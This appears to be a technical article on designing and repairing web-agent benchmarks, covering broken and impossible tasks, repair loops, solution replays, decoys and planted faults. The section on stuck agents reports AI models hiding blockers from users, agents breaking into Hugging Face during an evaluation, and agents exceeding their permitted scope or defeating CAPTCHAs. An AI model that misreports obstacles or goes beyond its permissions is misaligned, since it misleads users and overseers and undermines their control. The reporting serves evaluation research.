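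In a set of 185 office tasks from WorkArena++, every model failed the same four because an item was missing from the site's catalogue. Leaving those tasks out would raise Gemini 3 Pro's score only from 41.6% to 42.5% and wouldn't change the ranking. Browser and network failures affected one or two WebArena tasks per model.

The third kind of error is arguably the agent's fault. In another benchmark, VisualWebArena, up to 11 pages were too long for the 4-billion-parameter model to read, but models with 9 billion or more parameters could read them.

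Keeping every error in the score makes it harder to inflate an agent's results, but it can hide a broken group of tasks. Every model in the study scored zero on all 57 WorkArena++ tasks that involve dashboards. These tasks may just be hard, but if all 57 were broken, excluding them would raise Gemini 3 Pro's score from 41.6% to about 60%.

### Replacing a task, or the whole site

Xue and colleagues promise to replace any Online-Mind2Web task that stops working with one of similar difficulty. They measure difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, counting up to five as easy, six to ten as medium, and 11 or more as hard. Replacing tasks keeps the benchmark the same size, but step counts miss much of what makes a task hard, such as near-identical decoys.

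A small edit can make a task easier. Akkil and colleagues describe how Skyvern's developers changed a task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars. Few recipes have a perfect rating, so the original task often required going through several pages of results.

Testers also need a consistent rule for dates. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, and testers have moved these dates forward by different amounts. A date eight months away can take many more clicks on a calendar than one next week. Emergence WebVoyager sets its dates relative to the day of the test, for example 20 days ahead, so the number of clicks stays roughly the same.

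When a task becomes impossible, Akkil and colleagues recommend removing it and recalculating every earlier score without it. This keeps old and new results comparable, but it works only if earlier testers published their results task by task.

*WebHarbor* instead replaces the live sites with self-hosted copies. Four agents all scored higher on its copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the live ones:

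| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 points |

The agents ranked in the same order on the copies as on the live sites, but the gaps between them changed. Qwen3-VL-235B led GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites and by only 1.7 on the copies. *WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores on the copies to fewer blocks and less outdated content. The copies may also be easier to use, since they simplify features such as interactive maps, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

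### Tasks that are meant to be impossible

Some tasks are designed to have no solution, and the agent should say so. *WebArena* (2023) includes tasks that are impossible because the site lacks the necessary information or feature, or because the user lacks permission. In one, the agent must find the phone number of a shop called OneStopShop, which isn't on the site. The idea comes from tests that include unanswerable questions for language models.

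WebArena's expected answer to these tasks is "N/A" or an equivalent reply, so an agent can pass without looking for the phone number. The GPT-4o agents in the WAREX study that gave up after a single server error would do well on such tasks, but for the wrong reason.

The revised version, WebArena Verified, requires a structured reply with an explicit status code, which a program can check without interpreting the agent's wording. This fits the benchmark's wider move to rule-based grading, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) credits with making results more stable and reproducible. But the status code alone doesn't show whether the agent searched properly before it gave up.

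An agent that always gives up can get a respectable score if a benchmark has enough impossible tasks. In Lù and Reddy's WorkArena++ set, 26 of the 185 tasks are impossible, so an agent that refused every task would score 14.1% if the checker accepted a bare refusal.

| Agent | Score on the 26 impossible tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8% | 40.0% |
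| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 11.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.0% | 18.9% |
| Always gives up (calculated) | 100% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 3.8% | 2.2% |

The agent that does no work scores higher than the trained 9-billion-parameter model, which completed about 18 real tasks. Including the impossible tasks also narrows the gap between two other models. Flash Lite leads Qwen3.5-27B by about two points overall, but more than a third of Qwen's passes come from impossible tasks. On the other 159 tasks, Flash Lite passes about 23% and Qwen about 13%.

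Reporting two rates would prevent this. Let $d$ be the share of impossible tasks that the agent reports as impossible, and $f$ the share of possible tasks that it reports as impossible. An agent that always gives up has $d=f=1$, and one that never gives up has $d=f=0$. In both cases $d-f=0$, so neither gets credit for telling the two kinds of task apart.

Designers can also build tasks in pairs that share the same instruction. In one version of the lamp shop, Lamp C has a two-year guarantee, and in the other no lamp does. The agent passes the pair only if it buys Lamp C in the first version and reports in the second that no lamp qualifies. An agent that always gives up or always buys something then scores zero.

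### What an agent reports when it is stuck

An agent that can't finish a task may also fail to say why. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

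These results are another reason not to rely on an agent's own report, though they don't show how often the models would hide that a CAPTCHA or a dead link had blocked them on a website.

The agent may also try to get around the obstacle by doing something it has no permission to do. OpenAI built a test for this after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the permitted scope. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

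When a task is impossible or a site blocks the agent, a pass-or-fail score treats all of the agent's possible responses alike. Suppose a CAPTCHA stops an agent from checking the price of a hotel room. The agent might tell the user that it couldn't see the price, make one up, or try to defeat the CAPTCHA. None of these completes the task, but only the first informs the user correctly without breaking the site's rules. A tester can exclude the run from the success rate and still record how the agent responded.

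## Building and checking a test site before release

Excluding or replacing a broken task after a test costs more than finding the fault beforehand. On a self-hosted site, designers can look for most faults before any agent visits, using five checks:

1. Every link leads to a page.
2. An agent can reach every page it needs.
3. Pages agree with each other about the data.
4. Exactly one item satisfies the task.
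5. A known solution works in the browser that agents will use.

### Five checks on a small shop

Suppose a designer has a rough, eight-page draft of the lamp shop. The task is still to put the green desk lamp with a two-year guarantee in the basket.

| Page | Links on the page |
|---|---|
| Home | Desk lamps, Help, Compare guarantees |
| Desk lamps | Lamp A, Lamp B, Lamp C, Home |
| Lamp A, Lamp B, Lamp C | Desk lamps, Basket |
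| Basket | Home |
| Help | None |
| Delivery | Home |

The draft has three more faults that checking the links doesn't reveal. Lamp C costs $40 on the list and $45 on its own page. Lamp B's page also shows a two-year guarantee. Lamp C's "Add to basket" button shows a tick but saves nothing.

The first two checks need only the links. Let $P$ be the set of pages that exist, $D$ the set of links that appear on them, and $R$ the set of pages an agent can get to from Home. Then

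$$\text{broken links}=\{(p,q)\in D: q\notin P\},\qquad \text{unreachable pages}=P\setminus R.$$

The first formula finds the link to "Compare guarantees", which has no page. The second finds Delivery, because no page links to it. Neither finds Help, a page that Home links to but that has no links out. To find it, the designer can run the second formula backwards and list the pages from which an agent can reach the basket. Help is the only page missing from that list.

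| Check | What it finds in the draft | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Links | "Compare guarantees" has no page | Delivery and Help, since both exist |
| Reachability from Home | No page links to Delivery | Help, since Home links to it |
| Reachability of the basket | Help has no way out | Buttons that look normal but don't work |
| Data agreement | Lamp C has two prices | A price that is wrong in both places |
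| One target | Lamps B and C both qualify | Whether an agent can buy either lamp |
| Solution replay | Lamp C's button saves nothing | Faults away from the replayed path |

A designer who ran only the replay could fix the basket button and release the shop with the other five faults.

Repairs can also add faults. If the designer builds the missing comparison page, the guarantees it lists have to match those on the lamps' own pages. The designer therefore needs to rerun the checks after each repair.

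### The defects in 500 generated sites

Zhang and colleagues ran checks like these on a large scale in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (August 2026). They generated 500 sites with a language model, covering shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government, with 6,842 tasks in total. The sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, of four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
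| Structural | A link to the checkout returns "page not found" |
| Semantic | A price field reads "TBD" |
| Consistency | A product costs $49 on the list and $59 on its own page |
| Feasibility | Nobody can click the "Add to cart" button |

The true number may be higher. When the researchers checked 80 of the unrepaired sites by hand, they found 1,286 defects, or about 16 per site, although they used a slightly longer list of categories.

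A program then tested whether each task was possible. It tried every available action from the starting page, then every action from each resulting state, until it completed the task or reached a step limit. Only 48.6% of the tasks passed.

Semantic and structural defects were the most common, but feasibility defects were the most likely to block a task, followed by structural ones. This ranking follows partly from the method, because a feasibility defect by definition leaves no way to complete the task. When several defects blocked the same task, Zhang and colleagues attributed the block to feasibility defects first, then to structural, consistency and semantic defects, in that order.

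A second experiment does not depend on the order in which blame is assigned. The researchers put defects back into repaired sites, trained a small agent on the result and measured how much its success rate fell. Feasibility defects caused the largest drop. Structural defects also caused a large drop when they cut off a page the task needed, while many semantic defects made little difference. The experiment measures harm to training rather than the number of blocked tasks, but its results support the same priorities for repair.

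### How the repair loop works

The repair software combines fixed rules with four language-model checkers, one for each type of defect. It acts on a reported defect if the checkers' confidence is high enough or the defect is severe enough. It starts with severe defects that affect many pages or block other repairs, and gives lower priority to defects that take more work to fix. After each repair, it rechecks the affected tasks and the pages within one link of the change. The loop ends when no critical defect remains and every task has at least one working sequence of actions.

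One of the 500 sites was a shop with the task of ordering a wireless mouse for less than $30. It had four faults:

- The cart page was missing.
- The mouse cost $24.99 on the list and $34.99 on its own page.
- "Add to cart" changed the page but didn't change the stored cart.
- The checker required a placed order, but no button could place one.

Fixing three of these would still have left the task impossible or its price ambiguous. This helps to explain why simple rules achieved so little on their own:

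| | Unrepaired | Fixed rules only | Full repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per site | 12.4 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Defects that block a task | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Possible tasks | 48.6% | 53.2% | 94.8% |
| Tasks people completed | 36.9% | 27.2% | 91.4% |
| Time per site | None | 30 seconds | 18 minutes |

The fixed rules found only 39.4% of the defects in the hand-checked sites, though 96.1% of the defects they reported were real. The full set of checkers found 87.2%, and 91.5% of the defects it reported were real. It's unclear why people did worse after the rule-based repairs than before.

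The loop uses the same kind of search to decide when a task is fixed and to produce the 94.8% figure, so it could be repairing sites to suit its own test. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program, which found 92.9% of 720 tasks possible. They also replayed 240 tasks themselves and completed 91.7%. The improvement is clearly real, even if 94.8% is a little high.

The repaired sites still have an average of about 2.6 defects that don't block any task. These could easily include the dead links and pages with little content that waste an agent's steps.

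### Replaying the solution

A search through a site's states can miss faults that appear only when a browser draws the page. To catch these faults in WebForge, Yuan and colleagues have an AI agent carry out each task's written solution in the same Chromium browser that the tested agents will use. The agent rejects a task if the final result doesn't match the expected answer, the solution's reasoning is wrong, the same action fails three times in a row, or the replay needs more than 50 steps.

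Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed (74.1%). Among consumer transactions, such as purchases and bookings, 115 of 180 tasks passed (63.9%), compared with 160 of 180 tasks for finding information (88.9%). Filtering therefore made the finished benchmark lean towards tasks with simpler controls. A person may have been able to complete some of the 326 rejected tasks, since the replaying agent can get stuck on a form.

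To see which stages of construction mattered, Yuan and colleagues removed two of them, the review that corrects the task plan before the site is built and the repair stage that fixes the site and adds pop-ups.

| Plan review | Site repair | Tasks generated | Passed the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 210 | 51.4% |
| No | Yes | 210 | 59.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1,260 | 74.1% |

The reduced versions ran on only 210 tasks, so the gain from site repair is about 17 tasks and could plausibly be chance. The gain of 14.6 points from reviewing the plan is too large to be chance, provided the 210 tasks were typical. Nobody tested a reviewed plan without site repair, so we don't know how much the repair adds when the plan is already good.

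A successful replay shows that one route works. In the wedding-venue task, the replaying agent opened eight of the site's 18 pages and never opened the other four venues. The task would have passed even if their buttons still hadn't worked.

A second replay could cover these side routes. On each page on the solution path, a program would open every link, check what appears and go back. The wedding site's search results page has only five venue links to check.

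Designers should also look at replays that pass but take many steps. The wedding task passed even though a date field took the agent ten steps. If a replay takes far more steps than the solution needs, a person should try the same form before release.

### What human reviewers find

*WebHarbor* (November 2026), a suite of 153 copied websites, relies much more on people. For each site, the designers first choose tasks, and coding agents then build the pages, data and forms those tasks need. This keeps the work manageable, since copying all of a site like Amazon is infeasible, but it encourages the coding agents to neglect everything outside the main path through each task.

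In a pilot with 26 sites, reviewers found broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing, on 14 sites. They found visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match the product, on 13. Coding agents often overlooked these problems, but people found them easily.

Each site then went through two or three rounds of review, at one to two hours per round. That is two to six hours per site, or roughly 300 to 900 hours for the whole suite. Reviewers compared each copy with the original, carried out every task and sent the coding agents a list of repairs.

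People have also found faults in resetting a site. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes sites that a coding agent built from screenshots. Four graduate students checked a small sample. Navigation worked in every case and search in 81%. The students judged 90% of the tasks possible, but the automatic checker was right about only 76%.

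The most common cause was a reset that filled the database with new random data. In the lamp shop, such a reset might give the two-year guarantee to Lamp A while the checker still had Lamp C as the correct answer. An agent that bought Lamp A would then fail, even though every link worked and exactly one lamp qualified. Chae and colleagues can detect this by rerunning each task's validation program after a reset.

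That program gets its answer through a code interface and doesn't click through the pages. It can confirm that a lamp exists even if the lamp's button is broken, so a replay in the browser is still needed.

*WebHarbor* has a stricter rule that the site's database must match the original byte for byte after each reset. A separate test restarts the site without resetting it and checks that an agent's changes are still there.

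### Using near misses to prevent shortcuts

A site can pass all five checks and still make a task too easy. If a search for a green desk lamp returns only Lamp C, an agent can buy it without reading about the guarantee. The same is true if the lamp's name includes "two-year guarantee" or if the target always comes first.

*WebHarbor*'s instructions to its coding agents say that each task should have one to three items that meet every condition and at least five near misses that fail exactly one. With five near misses, an agent that picks one of these items at random is right 17% of the time if there is one match and 38% of the time if there are three.

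The instructions also require designers to remove answers from product names, result counts and text snippets. Any detail an agent needs for its decision should appear on the item's page and match every other mention of it.

A near miss can make a careful agent open more pages only if the list doesn't show its flaw. A floor lamp with a two-year guarantee and a green desk lamp with a one-year guarantee each fail one condition. The agent can reject the floor lamp from the list, but it has to open the desk lamp's page to check the guarantee. Only decoys like the desk lamp add to the average of $k/2$ wrong pages that a careful agent opens. Designers should record where each decoy's flaw appears so they know how many wrong pages to expect.

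If a task has two or three full matches, the checker has to accept all of them.

### Should a test site keep its accidental dead ends?

Zhang and colleagues remove accidental faults so that they can learn about the agent from its failures. Bai and colleagues similarly argue against uncontrolled realism. If a page loads slowly or its layout changes during a run, a tester may not be able to tell whether the agent misread the page, planned badly or encountered a fault.

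The opposing argument is that real sites have dead links, failed requests and unfinished pages, so an agent that has only faced perfect sites may not cope with them. Yuan and colleagues make a similar argument about pop-ups and delays, although they repair dead links. Live benchmarks keep all such faults but lose many tasks to blocks and outdated pages.

A test site's accidental faults probably don't resemble those on the real web. A real shop with a missing cart page would lose its sales and fix the page quickly. Its dead links are more likely to be in old articles or on pages for discontinued products. In the generated sites, faults made more than half the tasks impossible. Keeping these faults would make the test harder without making it much more realistic.

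Zhang and colleagues also trained small agents on unrepaired and repaired sites, then tested them on WebShop, a separate shopping benchmark. The agent trained on unrepaired sites scored 29.6% and the one trained on repaired sites scored 37.2%, so practice with accidental faults didn't seem to help.

*WebHarbor* reports a similar result on live sites. A small model trained only on its clean copies scored 81.2% on WebVoyager, compared with 74.1% for a model with the same starting point that trained on the live web. But the two models trained on different tasks, and the scores leave out invalid runs, such as those that a CAPTCHA stopped, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents handle the worst obstacles.

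The case for realism is stronger for comparing agents. GPT-5.2's checkpoint pass rate was 2.8 points higher than Qwen3-VL-235B's on Bai and colleagues' clean sites, but 1.1 points lower with pop-ups. These gaps are small, but they show how adding interruptions to a test could change which agent ranks higher.

Clean sites are also becoming too easy for the best agents. On *WebHarbor*'s 306 test tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% when graded by the scripted checkers and 95.4% when graded by an AI judge. If the judge's score is accurate, the test has little room left to separate strong agents.

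### Planting faults deliberately

A designer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by repairing the site first and then adding chosen faults, as Bai and colleagues do in StressWeb. People check and correct the clean sites. Agents then attempt every task, with the same instructions, in one clean version and six that each have a different type of disturbance.

This works only if a tester can reproduce each fault, see when it happened and compare the result with a clean run, as with the matched pages for pop-ups.

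WebForge's pop-up doesn't meet the first condition. It appears after a delay of 5 to 15 seconds, which the site picks at random each time. The agent may be typing a search when the pop-up appears in one run and filling in a form when it appears in another.

A fixed random seed would make the pop-up's delay the same in every run, but agents that work at different speeds can still meet it at different points in the task. If the delay is nine seconds, an agent that takes three seconds per step meets the pop-up after its third step, while one that takes 12 seconds per step meets it during its first. Triggering the pop-up on a certain page or after a certain number of actions avoids this.

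Random click failures have a similar problem. If the software draws one random number per click, an agent that makes an extra click early on gets different luck for the rest of the run. The designer can instead tie each result to the button and the attempt:

$$\text{the click fails if } h(\text{seed},\text{button},\text{attempt})<r.$$

Here $r$ is the chosen failure rate, and $h$ is a function that turns its three inputs into a fixed number between 0 and 1. Two agents that press the same button for the second time therefore get the same result, whatever they did before. Using several seeds prevents one unlucky arrangement from having too much effect on the score.

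The log should record which fault occurred, the step and page where it occurred, and the site's state before and after. Without this record, a reviewer may mistake a planted failure for an agent's bad click.

The realism of planted faults depends on which faults the designer chooses and how often they occur. Kara and colleagues chose theirs from studies of common web failures, including scripts that load late and leave buttons broken for ten seconds. This is better than guessing, but those studies date from 2005 to 2011, and the web has changed a lot since then. Bai and colleagues made 35% of actions fail, which was useful for comparing agents, but no ordinary shop would fail that often. Scores can't predict how an agent would do on a live site unless faults are about as frequent in the test as they are on that site.

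The designer also has to replay the solution with each fault switched on, because a planted dead end might block the only route to the target.

### A short specification

**Decoys**

- Make each decoy fail exactly one condition, and state the failing detail clearly on the site.
- Record whether the agent can see that detail on the list or only on the item's own page.
- Give every decoy a full page and the same controls as the target, so that missing content doesn't reveal the answer.
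- Shuffle the target's position with a recorded seed.
- Count the items that meet the whole instruction. If there is more than one, accept them all or add a condition.

**Placeholders**

- Use them only for pages that no task needs, such as careers or press pages, and never for an item that could be the answer.
- Say that the page is missing from the site, not that the item is "unavailable".
- Provide one link back to the previous list, and no links that lead to the same placeholder.
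- Log each visit separately from server errors and dead buttons.

**Redirects**

- Forward an old or alternative address only to the page it stands for, and never send a wrong item to the target.
- If the requested page doesn't exist, say so on the page where the agent arrives.
- Log both the requested address and the final one.
- Accept every address that shows the correct page, but also check that the agent did what the task asked.

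**Before release**

- Run all five checks on the clean site, open every side link along the solution's path and have a person try the main forms.
- Reset the site twice and confirm that the data and the expected answers stay the same.
- Give each planted fault its own switch, a fixed seed, a log entry and a trigger based on pages or actions.
- Replay the solution with each fault on, and keep the clean version for comparison.
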